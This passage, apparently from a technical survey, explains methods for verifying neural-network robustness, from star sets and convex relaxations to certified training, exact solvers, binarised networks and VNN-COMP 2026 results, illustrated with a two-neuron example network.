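Its lowest value is −0.5, the same as for the triangle, but its highest value is 3.5, above the true maximum of 2.5. This happens because the lower line allows h = −1 at z = −2, although a ReLU output is never negative. Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and the similar method DeepPoly achieve better results than the zonotope method DeepZ because they do not require equal slopes. PyRAT, which came third in both tracks of the 2026 competition, still uses several variants of zonotopes.

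A star set adds linear constraints on the multipliers, which lets it describe shapes that a zonotope cannot. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, define such a set for images as

x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ,  where Ca ≤ d

The anchor c and the generators v₁ to vₘ are images, and the matrix C and the vector d define the constraints on the multipliers a. The method passes the set through a convolutional layer by applying the layer to the anchor with the layer's bias and to the generators without the bias. The constraints stay the same, and the result is exact.

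Max pooling, which also occurs in the traffic-sign benchmark, is one source of the approximation. Suppose a block has the four pixel values 4 + a, 3, 2 and 0, with a between −2 and 2. The largest is 4 + a if a ≥ −1 and 3 otherwise, so an exact analysis must continue with two star sets. The approximate analysis keeps one set and introduces a new variable b for the maximum, with the constraints b ≥ 4 + a, b ≥ 3 and b ≤ 6. At a = −2 the true maximum is 3, but b can be as high as 6. For an unstable ReLU node, the three inequalities of the triangle constrain the new variable, so the lower bound for the two-neuron network is again −0.5.

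Finding the exact range of a pixel in a star set requires solving linear programs. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per program, a 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about ten hours. Their tool, NNV, therefore estimates the ranges roughly first and solves linear programs only where these estimates leave more than one candidate for the maximum.

| Method | Range of the margin (true range: 0.5 to 2.5) | Main cost |
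|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 to 2.5 | About two runs of the network |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Backward passes from every layer |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | −0.5 to 4.5 | Backward passes from every layer |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 3.5 | One forward pass, with a new term for each unstable node |
| Triangle or approximate star set | −0.5 to 2.5 | Linear programs for many or all nodes |

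### How spurious counterexamples arise

A linear program that returns the bound −0.5 also returns a point where the relaxed margin has this value. In the two-neuron network, (1, 0) is one such point. There z₁ = z₂ = 1, and the triangle allows h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, which gives a margin of −0.5. But the network computes h₁ = h₂ = 1, which gives a margin of 0.5. Although (1, 0) is a real input, the counterexample is spurious because the relaxation assigns it hidden values that the network does not produce.

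If the constant is 1.8 instead of 2.5, the relaxation's bound drops to −1.2, and (1, 0) is still one of its worst points. This time the network's actual margin at (1, 0) is 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2, so the counterexample is real. The bound alone gives "unknown" in both versions, although only the first network is robust. Running the second network once at (1, 0) reveals the violation.

Even if the suggested point is spurious, the ball may contain a genuine counterexample elsewhere. Interval bounds provide no candidate point here, because no input produces their worst case, h₁ = h₂ = 2.

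### Why a better relaxation of each neuron is not enough

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains all the input-output pairs of a ReLU node whose input lies between l and u. In the example, the ranges from −2 to 2 are also exact, so no convex relaxation that treats each node separately, as a function of its summed input z, can give a better bound than −0.5.

Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers. Some relax the network directly and search for the lowest margin, while others solve a dual problem, which searches for the best provable lower bound on that margin. The researchers proved that under mild conditions the best possible bound is the same for both approaches, then measured how much precision it loses. The following figures are percentages of all test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to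 1, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each.

| Training | ε | Proved by fast linear bounds | Proved by the best triangle relaxation | Proved by an exact solver | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

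For the network trained on attacked images, solving the relaxation as well as possible raised the share of images proved robust by about 10 percentage points over the fast bounds. The exact solver, with up to an hour per image, added another 27. Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius that each method could prove on ten images per dataset. For the MNIST networks not trained for provable robustness, an attack needed a radius 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proved one to find a counterexample, and the true robust radius lies between the two.

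The limit applies only to relaxations that treat each neuron as a function of its summed input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but considers its individual inputs. In the two-neuron network, h₁ cannot exceed 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. Similarly, h₂ cannot exceed 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which proves that the margin is at least 0.5. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm built on such inequalities beat the strongest possible method that uses only the summed input.

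A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several nodes together. The triangle constraints for the two nodes add up to h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 + x₁, but the tightest joint constraint is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, which gives the exact minimum of 0.5. This raises the question of whether a relaxation that constrains enough nodes together could be exact for every network.

Mao and colleagues proved that it cannot. One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with the outputs

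u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but when both outputs are positive their sum is at most 1. The true minimum of the final output is therefore 1. A convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the final output would be 0. Even the best convex relaxation of the first layer allows this point, and constraints on later layers cannot remove it. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

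Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem either. For any fixed share of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the relaxation fails. They do this by inserting layers between the two critical parts that pass their input on unchanged. They also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, whereas the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. All their proofs are formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. But constructing the equivalent network uses the exact bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. To guarantee an answer on an arbitrary network, a verifier has to combine relaxation with splitting into cases.

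### Certified training

Another way to get tight bounds is to change the network. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so that the finished network is easier to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the basic form of the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst margins that the bounds allow)

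Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ and increases the radius to its final value. The second term is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. To reduce it, training must make the network more robust or the bounds tighter, and it usually does both.

Changing a network to tighten its bounds can reduce its accuracy. For example, a variant of the two-neuron network computes 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁). Its true minimum is 0.5, the same as the original margin's, and interval bounds find it exactly because no terms in the calculation have to cancel. But the variant ignores x₂, so this change would make a classifier less accurate if it needed x₂ to distinguish two classes.

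In the table of MNIST results, the fast bounds proved 81.7% of the images robust for the network trained for provable robustness, and the exact solver could add only about 4 percentage points. However, errors on unaltered digits rose steeply with the training radius. This network misclassified 4.1% of them, compared with 2.1% after normal training, and networks of the same size trained for radii of 0.2 and 0.3 misclassified 15.7% and 39.2%.

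Newer methods still pay a high price. The usual measure, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it, is certified accuracy: the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness. Standard accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly without any change. Ladner and colleagues give both for classifiers trained with a recent method, MTL-IBP:

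| Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Good conventional networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the loss in accuracy at ε = 8/255 is almost 40 percentage points. Lipschitz-based methods do better at this radius, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. These methods limit how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes, so a large enough margin at the original image proves that the network is robust there.

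The certified accuracies in the table come from the exact verifier α,β-CROWN. Faster, approximate bounds alone would have certified fewer images, because recent training methods give up some tightness to regain accuracy. MTL-IBP mixes the loss based on interval bounds with the loss on attacked images. SABR computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around an attacked image. These bounds are useful for training even though they are not valid for the whole ball, and a sound verifier can check the finished network.

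This compromise leaves less work for training and more for verification. A wider version of the first CIFAR-10 network reached a standard accuracy of 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, and verification timed out on 14.3% of the images. If the network were robust on all of those images, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network, so it is unclear which network is more robust.

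Interval bounds are the loosest of the methods in this section, yet Kaulen and colleagues note that training with them currently gives the best results among methods that build on such bounds. A tighter bound on a trained network evidently isn't necessarily a better training objective. Mao and colleagues suggest that multi-neuron relaxations might be more effective, but leave this to future work.

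Comparisons between training methods also depend on how carefully researchers tune each method. Most publications report a single setting per method, although each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated procedure to search for the best combinations of the two and found many settings that beat the published ones. With all methods tuned this way, recent progress looked much smaller than in the original papers, especially at larger radii. SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

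### Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network's layers, but its guarantee concerns a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p > 0.5, the smoothed label is the same for every image within a distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since p is estimated from samples, the certificate may be wrong. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.1%. With these settings, the certified radius is only about 0.8 even if all the copies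 get the same label. For a traffic-sign image with 2,700 pixel values, that covers the usual pixel ball up to about ε = 3.9 on the scale from 0 to 255. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a standard accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 44.3% at a radius of 0.75. Conformal guarantees, such as those from NNV, apply to the original network, but unlike a sound outer bound, they don't cover every input in the ball.

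## Exact verification: searching every case

An exact verifier usually begins with the same outer bounds as an approximate one. If the lower bound on the margin is negative, it divides the allowed inputs into cases instead of returning "unknown". It bounds each case separately and keeps dividing those that remain unresolved. In a case that fixes a ReLU node as active or inactive, that node is linear and no longer needs a relaxation.

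The two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ shows how this works. The triangle relaxation gives it a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting on the sign of z₁ = x₁ + x₂ produces two cases:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5 and the case is closed.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Relaxing h₂ gives a margin of at least 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is −0.5 at the point (1, 1). The case stays open.

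At (1, 1) the relaxation allows h₂ = 1, although the network computes h₂ = 0. The verifier therefore splits the open case on the sign of z₂ = x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5.

All three final cases have a margin of at least 0.5, so the network is robust. Two nodes allow four combinations of active and inactive, but the verifier needed only three cases because it proved the first without dividing it. Exact verification of larger networks is feasible only because most combinations never have to be checked separately.

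"Exact" refers to real-number arithmetic, so the caveat about rounding still applies.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable ReLU node with input z between l and u and output h, one adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

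If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and h ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. Together the two cases describe the ReLU function exactly.

A general-purpose solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the last two constraints gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. For the two-neuron network, the solver starts with the value −0.5, reached for example at the point (1, 0) with both δ variables equal to 0.75. It then sets one of them to 0 and to 1 in turn, which leads to the three cases above.

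The limits l and u must be valid but need not be tight. With −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the first bound for the two-neuron network would be −8.5 instead of −0.5. The final answer would be the same, but with such loose limits in a large network, the solver would have to examine many more cases. The α,β-CROWN team therefore uses this encoding only for smaller networks and takes l and u from α-CROWN, according to the team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

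Solvers also add cutting planes, which are constraints that hold for every genuine solution but exclude some fractional ones. For example, the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ makes splitting unnecessary for the two-neuron network. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes to its bound computation.

Mixed-integer programming produced one of the first complete answers for an image classifier. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) examined a classifier of MNIST digits at ε = 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the samples and certified the rest as robust. Other networks of that period were harder to verify. For the network that Salman and colleagues trained on attacked images, the exact solver found neither a proof nor a counterexample for about 18% of the test images.

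### SMT solving: Reluplex and its successors

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. An obvious way to use them is to encode each ReLU node as "either active or inactive" and have the solver try the combinations. Katz and colleagues report that in practice this comes close to the worst case of 2ⁿ subproblems for n ReLU nodes. They also report that earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

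Their algorithm, Reluplex, postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from some assignment of values and repeatedly corrects variables that are outside their limits. Reluplex stores every node as two variables, the input z and the output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). It looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs the nodes where h and ReLU(z) still differ.

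In the two-neuron network, a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. The values x₁ = x₂ = 1, z₁ = 2, z₂ = 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5 satisfy all the linear constraints, but h₂ should be 0 because z₂ is 0. Raising z₂ to 0.5 makes it match h₂, but requires lowering x₂ to 0.5, since x₁ cannot exceed 1. That reduces z₁ to 1.5, which no longer matches h₁. Lowering h₁ to 1.5 reduces the sum h₁ + h₂ to 2, which is too small. No counterexample exists, so these repairs can never succeed, and Reluplex eventually has to split on a node. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, for instance, h₁ is 0 and h₂ cannot reach 2.5 alone.

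Splitting guarantees that the search ends, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that it is often unnecessary. On the aircraft networks, avoiding splits shrank the search space by at least an order of magnitude. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Marabou is based on Reluplex and adds parallel computing. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, uses another idea from SMT solvers, conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver records the reason as a new condition, which rules out other combinations that would fail for the same reason. In the two-neuron network, the case z₁ ≤ 0 fails, so the solver records that the first node is active in every counterexample. NeuralSAT detects such failures by computing outer bounds on the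 network, so it too uses an approximate method inside an exact search.

### Branch and bound with fast bounds

Solving a linear program for every case gives tight bounds but is slow. α,β-CROWN instead uses the backward passes of CROWN, which give looser bounds but can run on many cases at once on a graphics processor.

CROWN has to be adapted for this purpose because it computes the minimum over the whole ball, including inputs that do not belong to the case. The variant with margin 2.5 + h₁ − h₂ illustrates the problem. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and relaxing h₂ gives

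margin ≥ 1.5 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

The minimum over the ball is −0.5, at (−1, −1). But this point violates x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. β-CROWN deals with this by subtracting β(x₁ + x₂), where β is any number that is not negative:

margin ≥ 1.5 + (0.5 − β)x₁ + (1.5 − β)x₂

Within the case, the subtracted term is never negative, so the new expression is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the minimum of this bound over the ball is 0.5, which is positive, so the case is verified. When a network has many splits, each split node has its own β. The verifier adjusts these multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

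Instead of splitting on nodes, a verifier can divide the input ranges. This narrows the range of every node at once, so all the relaxations become tighter. For the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, the triangle relaxation gives the following bounds after two divisions of x₁:

| Range of x₁ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.17 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |

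Repeatedly halving the range of x₂ also leads to a proof, but it takes four pieces. The choice of what to split affects the running time of every exact method, and tools use heuristics to make that choice.

Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs. The aircraft networks have five. The smallest traffic-sign network has 2,700, and splitting each of them once would produce more than 10⁸¹² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU nodes on larger networks.

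Search can compensate for loose bounds on the aircraft networks. Agate, an early-stage entrant in the 2026 competition, combined interval bounds with input splitting and proved 85 of the 139 properties that hold. SuperSimple, which uses the much tighter α-CROWN bounds but never splits, proved 54. The comparison is not quite fair because Agate used a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

The leading tools combine good bounds with search. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best performers in both 2025 and 2026 were linear bound propagation methods that run on graphics processors within a branch-and-bound framework. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines bound propagation,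 zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver.

The number of cases depends less on a network's size than on how many of its nodes are unstable. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It replaces stable nodes with equivalent combinations of unstable ones. A node whose input z always lies between 1 and 3, for example, has the output z, which one can also write as

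ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

Both new nodes are unstable. On this benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, SuperSimple proved 28 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 96.

### Exact star sets

The exact version of the star-set method moves forwards through the network. When a star set reaches an unstable ReLU node, the method splits it in two. One part gets the constraint z ≤ 0 and outputs 0, and the other gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and outputs z. Both parts are star sets, so the method can continue with the next node. After the last layer, the union of all the star sets is exactly the set of outputs that the network can produce.

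For the two-neuron network, the method ends with four star sets, one for each combination of active and inactive nodes, and their margins together cover the true range from 0.5 to 2.5. Branch and bound needed only three cases because it stopped dividing as soon as a bound was positive. When the property is false, the extra work lets the method describe all the counterexamples instead of returning just one, because each final star set still records which inputs lead to it.

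Tools based on star sets try to avoid the full enumeration. NNV first tests sampled inputs, then tries increasingly precise relaxations, and uses the exact analysis only if these fail. Another tool, nnenum, mixes several levels of abstraction without giving up completeness. Its results in 2026 show where the approach does well:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Proved by bounds alone (SuperSimple) | Proved with star sets (nnenum) | Proved by bounds and search (α,β-CROWN) |
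|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 14 | 59 | 59 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 54 | 139 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 161 | 262 | 418 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 120 | 79 | 121 |

nnenum matched the winner on networks with four or five inputs, but with thousands of inputs it did no better than bounds alone, and considerably worse on malware. The organisers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost, but only α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor here.

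### Binarised networks

The sign function in the traffic-sign networks hampers attacks as well as relaxations. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump at zero, where it is undefined, so an attack can't use it to work out how to change the image. Training replaces this gradient with an artificial one, and an attack can do the same, but the attack then follows the gradient of a different function.

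A small example shows the effect of the loose relaxation. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and let

s₁ = sign(x),  s₂ = sign(x − 0.5),  margin = 1 + s₁ − s₂

The true minimum of the margin is 1, because s₂ can be +1 only if s₁ is too. A verifier that uses only the fact that both values lie between −1 and 1 gets a lower bound of −1. The tightest linear constraints for each node raise this to −1/3, which is still too low to prove that the margin is positive. Splitting at x = 0.5 proves that the margin is at least 1. If x ≥ 0.5, both signs are +1 and the margin is 1. If x < 0.5, s₂ is −1 and the margin is 2 + s₁, which is at least 1.

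All the exact methods also work for sign nodes, and a binarised network, unlike a ReLU network, can also be verified by translating it into pure logic.

Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, treats a sign node much like a ReLU node, with two cases in which the output s is 1 when the input z ≥ 0 and −1 when z < 0.

**SAT.** A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, but these are enough to encode a node whose inputs and weights are all −1 or +1. For example, a node that computes the sign of a + b − c outputs +1 exactly when at least two of the conditions "a is +1", "b is +1" and "c is −1" hold. Every node becomes a counting condition of this type, and the solver searches for an assignment that violates the property. Each pixel must also have a finite set of possible values, so a proof covers only images made of those values, unless the network itself rounds its input to them.

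**Integer programming.** If z is a whole number between l and u, two constraints and a 0/1 variable δ describe a sign node:

z ≥ l(1 − δ),  z ≤ (u + 1)δ − 1,  s = 2δ − 1

The constraints require z ≥ 0 when δ = 1 and z ≤ −1 when δ = 0. The difficulty again arises when the solver allows fractional values of δ. For a node with 100 inputs of −1 or +1, l is −100 and u is 100. At z = −10, the correct value of δ is 0, but the constraints allow any value up to 0.9.

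Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, reduce this looseness by working through the network layer by layer. For each node, they first solve a small problem involving only the preceding layer to find out whether δ must be 0 or must be 1. They then look for pairs of nodes that restrict each other. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the second node can be +1 only if the first is, so δ₂ ≤ δ₁. The margin equals 1 + 2(δ₁ − δ₂), so this constraint alone proves, without a split, that the margin is at least 1. They also solve one problem covering all rival classes instead of a separate problem for each, which made verification three to seven times faster.

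Kim and Luedtke tested nine MNIST networks with 200 to 1,100 hidden nodes and a time limit of one hour. On 445 questions, the layer-by-layer constraints reduced the average time (a geometric mean) from 211.7 to 25.5 seconds and raised the number answered from 376 to 431. The average number of cases in the search fell from about 9,200 to 7. Most of these questions limit the sum of all pixel changes rather than the largest change. For limits on the largest change (the maximum norm), they report results on one network, which has 400 hidden nodes. The largest radius they could verify averaged 0.032, or about 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 0.018 for the older method that treats each rival class separately.

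**Exact star sets.** *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) extended NNV to sign nodes. The method splits a star set in two at z = 0 and gives one part the output −1 and the other +1. After a whole layer of sign nodes, every star set has shrunk to a single point, a list of −1s and +1s, so later layers cause no further splits. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how many different lists the first layer of sign nodes can produce, and only slightly on depth.

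This helps explain the results on fully connected MNIST networks. Exact verification took about 0.8 seconds per image on a network with 220 nodes and 3 to 5 seconds on one with 1,220, even at ε = 15, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255. Marabou reached its 5,000-second limit on all the larger networks and on many questions about the small one. But Ivashchenko and colleagues ran it with settings from an earlier publication, which switch off two ways of tightening its bounds, so the comparison is weak evidence of what SMT solving could achieve with good bounds.

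The ranking changed on convolutional networks, where exact star sets ran out of time and memory on four networks that EEVBNN, a SAT-based tool, had handled. The approximate version settled only 10% to 15% of the MNIST questions and 57% to 66% of the CIFAR-10 questions, while EEVBNN answered all of them in less than half a second each. EEVBNN has an advantage here because its inputs lie on a grid and its networks were designed for solvers, with many weights set to zero.

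| Encoding | Inputs | Networks | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT (Marabou) | Continuous | 220 nodes; no answers on larger fully connected ones | 7 seconds to over 5,000 |
| Exact star sets (Ivashchenko and colleagues) | Continuous | 220 to 1,220 nodes, fully connected | 0.8 to 6 seconds |
| SAT (EEVBNN) | Grid | Up to 4 convolutional and 3 fully connected blocks | 0.02 to 0.4 seconds |
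| Integer programming (Kim and Luedtke) | Grid | 200 to 1,100 nodes, fully connected | 25.5 seconds on average |

The rows concern different networks, radii and distances, so the times can't be used to rank the methods, but they do indicate the scale on which exact methods for binarised networks have worked. The traffic-sign networks are larger. In the 30-pixel one, the final layer alone receives 23,328 binary values, about 20 times the number of hidden nodes in the largest network that Kim and Luedtke tested. The specification also allows continuous inputs, so a grid can't be used directly. In the 2026 competition, no tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them and left nine undecided.

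### How far exact methods have scaled

VNN-COMP still tests the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on the original ten properties, so its results can be compared with the original ones. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Network size has grown much more. The aircraft networks have about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, roughly 10,000 times as many. Its input images have 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this network, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15.

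These proofs do not show that exact verification works for every network of this size. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. If only a few pixels can change, many nodes stay stable and there are few cases to search. Having few inputs can have the same effect. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools answered all 32 of its questions. One of the five was SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation.

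Robustness questions about ordinary images are still difficult to resolve, even for much smaller networks. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN resolved 160 of 200 questions in up to 100 seconds each. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove, so the success rate on unselected images would be higher. On six classifiers trained for provable robustness, α,β-CROWN resolved 38 of 60 questions, but these deliberately included 18 on which it had already timed out after 1,000 seconds.

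## How the counterexamples differ between methods

An exact verifier returns SAT whether it finds a counterexample through an attack before the proof attempt, from the relaxation, or in a case reached by branching. Exact star sets describe every counterexample in the ball rather than just one. How a tool finds counterexamples affects which violations it misses and how far the counterexamples are from the original image.

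### Tracing a violation through a run

The two-neuron network stops being robust when the constant in its margin drops from 2.5 to 1.8:

margin = 1.8 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the original image is at the centre, (0, 0). The counterexamples form a narrow strip along the edge x₁ = 1, covering 5.25% of the square.

Many tools begin with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. It repeatedly moves each input a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, and resets any input that leaves its range to the nearest allowed value. The attack does not move from the centre, because both ReLU nodes receive zero there and most software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero. It also does not move if it starts in the quarter of the square to the left of the centre, where x₁ is below −|x₂|, because both nodes are inactive there and the margin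 is 1.8 throughout.

The attack succeeds from the other three quarters. For example, an attack that starts at (0.5, 0) moves right to (1, 0), where the margin is −0.2. A random start therefore fails one time in four, and ten independent random starts all fail about one time in a million. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so nobody knows in advance how large its flat regions are or how many restarts it takes to avoid them.

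A search that doesn't use gradients can jump out of a flat region. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) runs such a search before Reluplex, which could take hours to find a counterexample by itself. The search changes the inputs by a step of a given size, keeps a change that lowers the margin, and halves the step if no change does. In the two-neuron network, a step of 1 in x₁ leads from (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0), and another step leads to the edge.

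If the attack fails, the verifier computes outer bounds. The worst points of the triangle relaxation are those with x₁ = 1. Like the point (1, 0) in the earlier example, they are real counterexamples when the constant is 1.8 but spurious when it is 2.5, and running the network is the only way to tell which they are.

A spurious candidate can be used to refine the analysis. In *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, Link (2025) traces the candidate back to the approximate step that introduced it, replaces that step with an exact computation, and repeats the analysis. The tool nnenum also replaces approximate steps with exact ones, but it starts with the first rather than looking for the one responsible.

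The relaxation can also narrow a random search. In the two-neuron network with the constant 1.8, the relaxed margin can be negative only where x₁ is at least −0.2. Sampling only from this part of the square raises the share of genuine counterexamples from 5.25% to 8.75%. For binarised networks, Ivashchenko and colleagues similarly draw 50 candidates from the part of the relaxation that violates the property and run the network on each. But their relaxation lets every undetermined sign node take any value from −1 to +1, whatever the input. It therefore gives no information about where in the ball a violation might be, and the 50 candidates are in effect random images.

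The verifier branches only when other methods fail. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first node is inactive and the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2, at the point (1, −1). The network's margin there is also −0.2, so the verifier has found a real counterexample after one split. If a counterexample exists, branching will eventually find one, because once a case fixes every unstable node, nothing is left to relax and the lowest margin computed is the network's actual margin at that input.

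| Source | Result for the constant 1.8 | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from the centre | None; the attack never moves | – |
| Attack from (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Triangle relaxation | Any point with x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| Case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Exact star sets | All counterexamples, 5.25% of the square | 0.9 to 1 |

Changing the constant to 1.99 shrinks the strip to about 0.25% of the square. The chance that 50 random points include a counterexample then falls from 93% to 12%. The gradient attack does as well as before because the slopes are unchanged and lead to the same edge, and it still fails when it starts in the same quarter. Exact search finds a violation with either constant. Random sampling therefore depends heavily on how rare the counterexamples are, while a gradient attack depends on the shape of the margin between its starting point and the violation.

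### The complete set of counterexamples

Exact star sets can return all the counterexamples because the multipliers in each final set still refer to the original input. The method adds the condition that the margin is at most zero to each final star set, then applies the resulting constraints on the multipliers to the input set. Ivashchenko and colleagues prove that the union of the resulting subsets of the input set is exactly the set of counterexamples.

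For the two-neuron network with the constant 1.8, the four final star sets give the following pieces:

- Both nodes active: the margin is 1.8 − 2x₁, so the piece consists of all points with x₁ ≥ 0.9 and |x₂| ≤ x₁. Its area is 0.19.
- Only the first node active: the piece is a triangle with corners at (0.8, 1), (0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1). Its area is 0.01.
- Only the second node active: the piece is the mirror image of this triangle, also with an area of 0.01.
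- Neither node active: there are no counterexamples.

The areas add up to 0.21, which is 5.25% of the square's area of 4. A single counterexample, such as the point (1, 0), shows that the network is not robust, but not whether counterexamples are common or rare.

In a binarised network, each star set shrinks to a single point at the first layer of sign nodes, so each piece of the ball either consists entirely of counterexamples or contains none.

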